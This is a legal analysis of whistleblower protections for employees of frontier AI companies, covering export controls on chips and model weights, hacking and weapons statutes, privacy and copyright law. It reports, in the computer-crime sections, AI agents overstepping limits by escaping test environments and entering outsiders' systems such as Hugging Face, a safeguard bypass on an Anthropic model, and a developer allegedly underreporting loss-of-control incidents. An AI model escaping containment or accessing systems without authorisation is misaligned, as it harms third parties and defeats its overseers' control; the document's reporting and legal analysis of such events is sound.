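The Export Administration Regulations govern "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS lists the most sensitive items, and companies can export most others without a licence, except to embargoed countries such as North Korea, weapons programmes, or restricted parties on BIS's Entity List.

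BIS can fine a company for exporting without a licence even if it made an honest mistake. The maximum is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A wilful violation is a crime, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Letting the person read a file on a screen can be enough. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees but not people on work visas, who include many AI researchers. In 2014 Intevac, an equipment maker in Santa Clara, paid $115,000 to settle charges that it had given controlled technology to a Russian engineer on its own staff. A colleague who noticed could have reported a violation even though the technology had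 not left the building.

A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the recipient's country would need one. For AI, that depends on how BIS treats chips and model weights.

### Chips

The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that before November 2026, companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. In January 2026, BIS eased its policy on some chips for China by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. One condition in the Federal Register capped shipments to China at 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States.

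Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If an exporter can't get enough information about a data centre's customers, that is a warning sign it has to resolve before shipping.

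The rule may also affect companies that sell AI models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule's preamble covers a data centre that rents computing power to a non-Chinese customer who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An employee of a frontier AI company who arranges computing power abroad could therefore come across a violation unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

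BIS also maintains that some of this business was illegal all along. It says a 2023 rule against exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already covered chips whose computing power Chinese companies rented. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules this reading as a retroactive ban, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rentals. Even if BIS is wrong, its position would help an employee show that she reasonably believed there was a violation.

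### Model weights and the letter to Anthropic

The Biden administration introduced the first controls on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Developers would have needed a licence to send covered weights to much of the world, with exceptions for American companies and those of close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

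Under the usual interpretation, model weights are now ordinary items under export controls. A company still can't send unpublished weights to a Chinese AI developer on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, but it doesn't need a licence to let a Chinese engineer on its own staff work with them.

BIS can change licence requirements for a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter expressly included deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, allowed certain "trusted partners", their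 foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but in late July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

For two weeks, a manager at Anthropic would have broken the licence requirement by letting a French colleague use Mythos. An employee could have reported that without proving the model was dangerous. But she would have needed to know about the letter, and the government never published it in the Federal Register, where it prints its rules. At another company, only the legal department might know about a similar letter.

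The letter's legal basis is open to doubt. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* points out that BIS had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but his letter applied worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, and no ruling has emerged. Even if the customer won, an employee who reported a breach of the order would probably keep her protection under California's section 1102.5, because she could reasonably rely on a formal order from a cabinet secretary.

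The controls began with a report from outside Anthropic. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. Commerce could act without finding that Anthropic had broken any law. An employee with similar evidence could therefore prompt BIS to act without having a violation to report, but would then lack the protection that depends on one.

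### Case C: weak security and theft

The regulations set no general security standard for model weights. If the employee in case C knows only that a capable foreign state could steal them, she has found a risk that someone else will commit a violation, because the thief would be the one exporting the weights without a licence.

American prosecutors treat companies whose employees steal their trade secrets as victims. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had copied the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal account. The government charged only Ding, though Google arguably should have caught him sooner.

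Weak security can be a violation by the company itself if the company has accepted a specific duty. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, including rules on who may see the technology, and breaking a condition violates the regulations, as does making a false statement to BIS. In his second letter to Anthropic, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place". If a company obtained such a letter by describing controls it didn't have, an employee could report the false description. An employee in case B could likewise report the company's claim that the model passed its safety tests, if the company had made that claim to BIS.

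The company may also be responsible if it provided the access itself. In 2016 the State Department, which runs separate controls on military technology, explained that a file's contents are not released just because someone could open it. If a foreign person does open it, whoever provided the access is the exporter. By the same reasoning, a company that gave all its staff access to controlled source code would commit a violation only when a foreign employee who needed a licence looked at it. The employee should therefore look for access logs before she writes about permissions. For model weights, she must also show that the country or recipient required a licence. Without a letter like Anthropic's, that will usually mean showing that the recipient was a restricted party or a foreign military's intelligence service.

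The hardest case for an employee is one in which managers know of an intruder and do nothing. The regulations forbid a company to proceed with a transaction if it knows that a violation is about to occur, and knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that one will. They also forbid anyone to hand over passwords knowing that this will release controlled technology without a licence. Suppose the security team traces an account to a Chinese military intelligence unit, and managers leave it open to avoid delaying a release. The company could argue that it never agreed to transfer anything, and the employee could answer that it kept giving access to someone it had identified. BIS has not publicly decided such a case, but her belief that this was a violation would be much easier to defend than a complaint about poor security.

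Evidence of this kind is often weak even inside government. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that concern over a China-linked group's access to Mythos partly prompted the June controls. The account had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

### Case A: support for weapons programmes

BIS requires a licence to export any item covered by its regulations, even one that is not on its control list, if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it to develop or produce biological weapons. American companies and individuals also need a licence to "support" such work, which includes performing a service that they know may assist it. This second rule avoids the dispute over whether remote access is an export, because answering a customer's questions through a chatbot can be a service.

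Both rules depend on what the company knows. The employee in case A might argue that a company is aware of a high probability that somebody will use its model to make a biological weapon if it has hundreds of millions of users and its own tests show that the model gives substantial help. That reading would also put makers of laboratory equipment at legal risk, since they know in general that a few buyers might be dangerous. BIS advises sellers to look for warning signs about a particular customer, and it has brought no public case against a developer simply for releasing a model. Most courts would probably ask whom the company believed it was helping.

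Suppose the company's monitoring flags an account that has spent weeks asking how to make a pathogen more transmissible, investigators connect it to a foreign weapons laboratory, and a sales manager keeps it open. An employee who knew this could report a likely violation of both rules. The criminal statutes on weapons raise a similar question about what the company knew.

Without such a customer, she could still send the test results to BIS and ask it to restrict the model, as it did with Anthropic's. Officials seem willing to use this power. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that the Pentagon's technology chief holds that view. But until BIS acts, she is reporting a danger rather than an export violation, so she would need a law that protects reports of danger, such as the one for employees of government contractors. The same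 applies in case F, where the company may be losing control of an unreleased model but has given no foreign person anything that needs a licence.

### What enforcement looks like

Most of BIS's large cases concern ordinary sales to forbidden customers. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling its products to a Chinese military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015 because its supercomputers were thought to support nuclear weapons work. Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary used another name for the customer and warned colleagues that the subject was sensitive. An employee who had seen those messages would have had clear evidence to report, without having to judge how much the software helped the weapons work.

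Investigations can be slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department now leads the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Megaspeed says it follows the law.

An internal report can have a quicker effect. BIS reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, and since 2024 its rules have allowed a higher penalty if a company deliberately decides not to disclose a significant one. Once an employee reports evidence of a violation in writing, the company's lawyers have to consider how not disclosing it could increase the penalty.

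### Rewards and protection for the employee

The Export Control Reform Act does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation or offer them awards. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report that a company has broken the export regulations. Elsewhere, an employee depends on state law, or on one of the federal statutes that protect employees of public companies and government contractors if her report also meets its conditions. Punishing her for reporting a wilful violation to BIS's criminal investigators could also be a crime under section 1107 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

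An employee who reports a sanctions violation is much better off. The Treasury Department administers most American sanctions, largely under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Sanctions ban dealings with certain countries, organisations and people, and generally cover services as well as goods. A frontier AI company that knowingly sold model access to a sanctioned Chinese hacking contractor could therefore break sanctions law even if remote access is not an export.

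Section 5323 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code rewards people who report sanctions violations. Congress created the programme for reports of money laundering and extended it to sanctions in December 2022. If the Treasury or the Justice Department collects more than $1 million because of original information that a whistleblower volunteered, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money collected.

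The same section forbids the employer to punish her for reporting to the Treasury, another federal agency, Congress or her own supervisor. She has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, half the time Sarbanes-Oxley allows, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. She can win her job back and twice her lost pay, and the company can't force her into arbitration. Unlike section 806, this protection applies at private companies, so it covers OpenAI's staff too.

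Section 5323, which governs the Treasury's whistleblower awards, doesn't list the Export Control Reform Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for most of the period from 2001 to 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act. In 2022, Congress added the emergency-powers act to the Treasury programme but left out the 2018 act. A report solely about unlicensed exports of chips or model weights therefore doesn't qualify for a Treasury award. If the same facts also lead to a sanctions case, the employee may receive a share of penalties from a related case brought by another agency.

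Sanctions and export control violations can overlap, as they did at ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. In 2012 Ashley Yablon, general counsel of its American subsidiary, told the FBI about ZTE's efforts to conceal sales of American technology to Iran. His statement leaked, and his career there soon ended. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion for violating both sanctions and export controls. The Treasury's part was about $101 million, which under today's programme would have brought an eligible whistleblower at least $10 million, but no such programme existed when Yablon spoke to the FBI.

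The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create an equivalent at BIS. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill by Senators Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) and Mark Warner (D-Virginia) would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their original information. It would forbid employers to dismiss or harass employees who lawfully report export violations. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The protection as described covers export-control violations generally, not only those involving chips, so it could help an employee who reported an illegal transfer of weights, but it would not help one who reported only that the weights were easy to steal.

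The Senate passed the whistleblower bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House, where it will lapse unless it passes by early January 2027. Democrats and Republicans have since pressed for tighter chip controls. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists three chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but the whistleblower bill is not among them. The three bills concern chip smuggling, congressional oversight of chip sales, and allied countries' exports of chipmaking equipment.

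## Computer-crime and weapons laws

The Commerce Department can fine a company for an illegal export made by mistake, but under the criminal laws on hacking and weapons, a prosecutor usually has to prove what somebody at the company knew or intended. This became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents began entering outsiders' computers without being told to.

### Intentional access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Its seven offences include obtaining national security information and damaging computers, according to a Congressional Research Service overview hosted by FAS. In case D, an AI agent enters an outside organisation's computers during a test. The closest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and so obtains information from a "protected computer", according to the text on GovInfo.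 Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial gain or took information worth more than $5,000.

The word "intentionally" matters most here. An earlier version of this offence required only that a person act knowingly. Congress raised the standard in 1986 so that the law would not cover people who accessed someone else's files by mistake.

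In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also narrowed what counts as exceeding authorised access. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his reason for doing so. By the same reasoning, a whistleblower who copies test results from a folder she is entitled to open does not commit this crime, although she may still face a trade-secret claim.

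Victims can sue under the act, but they have to prove the same intent. Congress also ruled out suits over the negligent design of software, and many people would attribute an agent's escape from a test to negligent design.

### Whose intent counts

An AI agent can't be a defendant, but a person who uses one to commit a crime can. Federal law treats anyone who willfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves, so a thief who instructs an agent to break into a bank's computers is as guilty as one who types the commands.

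In case D nobody gave that instruction. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the act would ordinarily prohibit what the agents did if a person had done it, but that no individual operator directed them. A company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains. A prosecutor would therefore need to show that an engineer or manager meant the agents to enter someone else's system, but OpenAI's staff meant them to attack the targets in a test.

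In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the act. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped the lab. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He said he had meant no damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. Nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter computers without permission, so the comparison fails on the point the court relied on.

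Courts have only begun to apply the act to AI agents. In June 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California heard Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose agent helps users shop on Amazon against Amazon's wishes (Kerr, 2026, *AI Agents and the CFAA*). The dispute is about whose permission matters. Perplexity intended its agent to use Amazon's site, so the ruling is unlikely to settle case D.

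### Restarting after a first incident

The company's position in case D is worse if it already knew that its agents had escaped. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, alleged this when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July, and that it resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

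According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Both accounts could fit the dates, because staff may have repaired a compromised system without knowing where the agents had gone. An employee who was there would know what the staff knew, and their messages from 5 to 7 July would be the best evidence she could give an investigator.

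If managers did know, restarting the tests was probably reckless, but recklessness alone isn't enough under the federal act. Its reckless-damage offence applies only to someone who intentionally gained unauthorised access. A prosecutor might argue wilful blindness. In 2011 the Supreme Court said that a person can count as knowing a fact if he believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. That argument would establish knowledge, but the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that this knowledge amounts to intent.

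The argument is stronger if staff leave an agent running after they learn that it is inside an outsider's system. OpenAI came close to this on 20 September, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California alleges that an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes. Human reviewers stopped the run two hours later. That delay would strengthen the argument considerably if someone had read the alert and let the run continue, but only slightly if nobody had read it.

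An employee's warning can therefore change the company's legal position. Suppose she writes to her manager that an AI agent is inside a hospital's network. The intrusion may have been an accident until then, but if the manager reads the message and does nothing, the company will find it much harder to call the rest of it an accident.

### California's hacking law

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502) has a lower threshold because it requires knowledge, which is easier to prove than intent. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed. The wording on causing access fits a company whose AI agents access computers.

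LASST relies on this law, which it can use through the "unlawful" ground of the Unfair Competition Law. It also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

The provision removes one defence, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. The provision also concerns harm to the plaintiff, and LASST says it knows of no agent that has hacked it. The injury it claims is the staff time it spent briefing regulators and the public. Hugging Face would be a stronger plaintiff but has indicated that it won't sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without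 merit", and no ruling has emerged. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is also a lawyer in Irreplaceable Education Fund's November suit against five AI companies.

An employee in case D doesn't need LASST to win, because reasonable cause to believe that the company broke section 502 is enough under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Her report should describe what managers knew as well as what the agent did.

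### Who reported the intrusions

For five days in July, Hugging Face thought a criminal was attacking it, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, and on 21 July OpenAI said that the models responsible were its own. If an OpenAI employee had recognised the agents on 17 July and called Hugging Face, section 1102.5 would not have protected the call, because the victim of an intrusion is neither a government agency nor her manager. The section could have protected a report to the FBI, which could have passed the information on.

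*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own security tests. Meta also reported that one of its models had breached a company, according to *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026). An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the public did not learn of it until September. A breach of Australian law would not help an employee under section 1102.5, so she would have to cite an American law that covers computers abroad, such as the federal hacking act.

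California's SB 53 was little help with these events because it makes developers report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone, and the Hugging Face attack did neither. By mid-November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told state investigators there had been more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. The larger number doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, but an employee who knows about the unpublished incidents could give the state attorney general details that the state says OpenAI has refused to provide.

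Officials have so far relied mainly on civil law. In August a coalition of 15 states wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" and named consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (City & State PA, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Florida's request for an injunction cites attempted hacks of the Commerce Department and the SEC "all without the Defendants' knowledge", as quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. If the defendants did not know about the attempts, they would have a good defence to a hacking charge.

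California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and let agents access outsiders' systems without authorisation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a term used in negligence law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No prosecutor has announced a criminal charge over any of these incidents.

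An employee may find it easier to report a cover-up than the intrusion itself. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony for hiding a hack of the company. The hackers had stolen data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers. While the FTC was investigating an earlier breach, Uber paid them $100,000 to keep quiet and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken nothing.

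It is also a federal crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to a federal agency about something that matters to its work. If a company told the FTC that it had found no other intrusions, an employee who had seen records of another could report a false statement. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion.

### Biological weapons and case A

Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The section also covers anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization" to do so.

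The company in case A, whose model gives substantial help toward a biological weapon, has no pathogen and no means of spreading one, so only the ban on assistance could apply. Knowledge here means awareness of the facts that make the conduct criminal, even if the defendant doesn't know that the law forbids it, as Just Security explains for criminal statutes generally. The company knows what its model can do, but it doesn't know of any group that is using the model to make a weapon. The ban also doesn't mention assistance to individuals, so if the user was acting alone, a prosecutor would have to use the general law on aiding and abetting.

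That law requires more than knowing that some customers are probably criminals. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of helping dealers who supplied drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the makers' alleged failure to stop sales by dealers they knew were breaking the law did not amount to aiding them. The company in case A knows less about its users than Mexico said the gun makers knew about their dealers. The same problem applies to the federal explosives law that Devin Kim cites against xAI.

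She could argue that someone with her training as a biologist could reasonably think it a crime to release such a model, and courts do allow for mistakes of law. But the company would reply that the statute punishes people who knowingly help with weapons work, and that she could not name such a person. Section 175 is therefore a weak basis for a report about the test result alone.

The employee's position changes if the company traces a suspicious account to a terrorist organisation on the State Department's list and keeps selling it access. Knowingly providing such a group with a service is a crime under a separate law on material support, whatever the company thought the group would do with it. The employee could report the sales without showing that the model helped to make a weapon.

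### Retaliating against an informant

The hacking and weapons statutes don't ban retaliation against whistleblowers or offer them awards. Section 1513(e) of Title 18, which Congress added through section 1107 of Sarbanes-Oxley, partly fills the gap because it applies to reports about any federal offence. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant:

- knowingly did something harmful to a person, which includes interfering with her job or livelihood;
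- intended to retaliate;
- did so because she had given a law enforcement officer truthful information about the commission or "possible commission" of a federal offence.

The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). Because the reported offence need only be possible, an employee in case D could tell the FBI about an agent's intrusion without proving that anyone intended it. But her information must be true, so section 1513(e) might not cover her if she misread a log and reported an intrusion that never happened. Laws based on reasonable belief could still cover her in that situation.

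She also has to choose the right recipient, because the section covers only reports to federal law enforcement officers. Gitau and colleagues say that a report to Congress or an attorney general would not qualify. That is true of Congress and state attorneys general, but probably not of the U.S. Attorney General, who supervises federal prosecutions. A report to her manager doesn't qualify either. The section applies abroad, so unlike section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, it could protect a Google DeepMind researcher in London who went to the FBI.

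Prosecutors must prove the intent to retaliate beyond reasonable doubt, and the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1734* treats that intent as a separate element of the crime. In a civil case under section 806, an employee needs to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. An employer with a file of her poor performance reviews can therefore lose the civil case and still avoid conviction.

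The employee can't sue under section 1513(e) herself, but she may be able to sue under racketeering law, which allows civil suits for triple damages and includes retaliation against informants among the crimes that can support them. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Chicago let David DeGuelle, a former tax employee of S.C. Johnson, sue this way after he alleged that the company had fired him for reporting tax fraud, though he later lost on other grounds. A racketeering claim requires a pattern of related crimes, so one firing is not enough.

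Prosecutors seldom use the section over a dismissal, and no frontier AI company is known to have been charged under it. California has a milder offence, which Gitau and colleagues cite as a model for the federal AI bill. Section 1103 of its Labor Code makes breaking section 1102.5 a misdemeanour, for which a manager can be jailed for up to a year. These laws may deter some managers, but an employee who has lost her job can't rely on a prosecutor to act. Someone dismissed after speaking to the FBI should tell the same agents and still file their own claim before the deadline.

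### What changed once agents acted

The events of 2026 strengthened Case D the most. An employee can now point to an outsider whose computers an agent entered, and to lawyers who have told a court that this breaks California's hacking law. Her belief that the company committed a federal crime remains weaker unless she can show that someone knew about the intrusion and let it continue.

The incidents also help an employee in case E if the skipped test was a safeguard meant to contain agents. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. An employee at another company who saw it doing the same could report this as deception before any agent escaped.

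In Case F, a model shows signs that its developers may be unable to control it. Whether an employee can report this as a computer crime now depends on whose computers the model enters. California says that OpenAI's agents also took over parts of the company's own infrastructure. That is a serious warning, but it is hard to call it hacking when no outsider's computer is involved. The employee has more to report if managers plan to give the model internet access. She can say that agents have escaped before, that this one behaves in the same way, and that an intrusion is likely. Some courts may accept a likely violation as enough. If the managers go ahead after reading her report, the report will also be evidence of what they knew.

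Case C has changed less, because the hacking laws punish the thief and not the company whose weak security allowed the theft. Section 175 requires a weapons project that the company knows it is helping. Case A lacks that element, and no agent's behaviour has made up for it.

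## Privacy and copyright law

A company can break privacy law or infringe copyright without meaning to, whereas a hacking charge usually depends on what someone at the company knew or intended. Engineers at frontier AI companies often know where the training data came from, whether customers agreed to its use, and who has access to it, so they can find clear violations to report. But these laws cover only the data that goes into a model or leaks out of it, and a company can comply with all of them while selling a model that gives substantial help toward a biological weapon.

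### California's consumer privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers larger businesses that handle Californians' personal information, including information about their own staff. According to the text in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, a company must tell people what it collects and why, at or before collection; use the information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for that purpose, or for a compatible one it has disclosed; and protect the information with reasonable security. If a company told customers that it used their chats only to answer them, then trained a model on those chats, an employee would have a violation to report.

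The Act excludes information that people have lawfully made public, so it covers a much smaller share of the web text in a training set than of the chats. People can also ask a company to delete their information. From January 2027, this right will extend to information the company got from other sources, such as data brokers, according to Legal 500's *The Privacy Bills That Are Becoming Law In California* (2026).

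The state attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforce the Act. They can seek about $2,700 for each violation, or about $8,000 if it was intentional or involved a child under 16, so the total can be large for a company with millions of users. Consumers can sue only over certain data breaches.

New regulations impose more specific duties on companies. Under CPPA (2026), a company with more than $100 million in revenue that handles enough personal information must complete its first independent cybersecurity audit report, covering 2027, by 1 April 2028. The auditor must examine who can access personal information and how the company monitors its network, and the company may not misrepresent any relevant fact to the auditor. An employee who saw her manager mislead the auditor in this way could report it without showing that anyone had stolen anything.

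The same regulations require a company to weigh the privacy risks before it sells personal information or processes sensitive kinds of it. An executive must then certify to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the company has done this. The regulations list physical harm as a possible risk, but only when it comes from processing people's information, so the assessment doesn't cover the danger that a model will help start an epidemic.

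### Children's data, breaches and FTC orders

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies if the service is aimed at children or the company actually knows that a user is that young. Since April 2026, a rule has also required companies to get separate consent before passing a child's data to others for training AI.

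The FTC, which enforces the act alongside state attorneys general, can seek fines for a first breach, which it usually can't do under section 5. It can also make a company delete a model. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms built from data that its diet app had allegedly collected from children without proper consent. Deletion is the most powerful remedy in privacy law for an AI company's critics, but the FTC would use it because of where the data came from, regardless of how safe the model was.

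Lawmakers are extending these rules to teenagers. California's latest version, which takes effect in January 2027, limits profiling of anyone under 18, though courts partly blocked an earlier version. By May 2026, the Senate's COPPA 2.0 bill had advanced, but the House version was still in committee (Mahoney, 2026, *Legislative Update & Authorization of CalPrivacy’s Positions on Pending Legislation*).

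Every state requires companies to notify people after certain data breaches, and many also require reasonable security. Since January 2026, California has generally required companies to notify affected people within 30 days of discovering a breach. A concealed breach is one of the simplest violations for an employee to report, because she only needs to show when the company found out and that it sent no notice.

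Google has also been under an FTC privacy order since 2011, and Meta has been under its current one since 2020. X, a sister company of xAI, accepted its latest order in 2022 after breaking a 2011 order that Peiter Zatko cited in his complaint about Twitter. Each current order requires a privacy programme, so an employee can report a missing safeguard even if a company without such an order could lawfully omit it. The FTC has announced no such order against OpenAI or Anthropic.

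### Protection for employees who report privacy violations

The California privacy act forbids retaliation against employees, but only for exercising their own privacy rights, such as asking to see the information their employer holds about them. It doesn't protect an employee who reports what the company does with customers' data, nor do the children's privacy act and California's data-security laws. In California, she can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code instead.

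CalPrivacy's staff think this is inadequate. The agency's deputy director for policy argued in *Legislation Update and Agency Proposals* (Mahoney, 2025) that protection which applies only after retaliation does little to encourage someone to come forward. In February 2026 Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021, which would add an award programme and anti-retaliation protection to the privacy act and is sponsored by CalPrivacy (2026). The bill would pay whistleblowers 15% to 33% of the money collected and let employees sue for double back pay, according to National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement* (2026).

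The bill never left its first committee. LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) lists no action after 2 March. Yuan (2026) reported in *California’s privacy-focused whistleblower bill stalled this year* that by 1 May the agency considered the bill unlikely to proceed. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so its supporters will need a new bill.

### Training on copyrighted works

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy a work, and developers copy works when they assemble a training set. Copying without permission is infringement unless an exception applies, and AI companies rely on the fair use exception. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) lists the four factors that courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the work's market. The first and last usually matter most. A defendant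 does better on the first factor if its use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to chatbots in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's model on books was fair use and that the company could scan print books it had bought, but he refused to excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate websites. He found that in early 2021 co-founder Ben Mann had downloaded 196,640 books that Mann knew were pirated, and that he had downloaded at least five million more copies that June (Lee, 2025, *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win*).

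Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training because the thirteen authors suing offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. But he wrote that such copying will often be illegal, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

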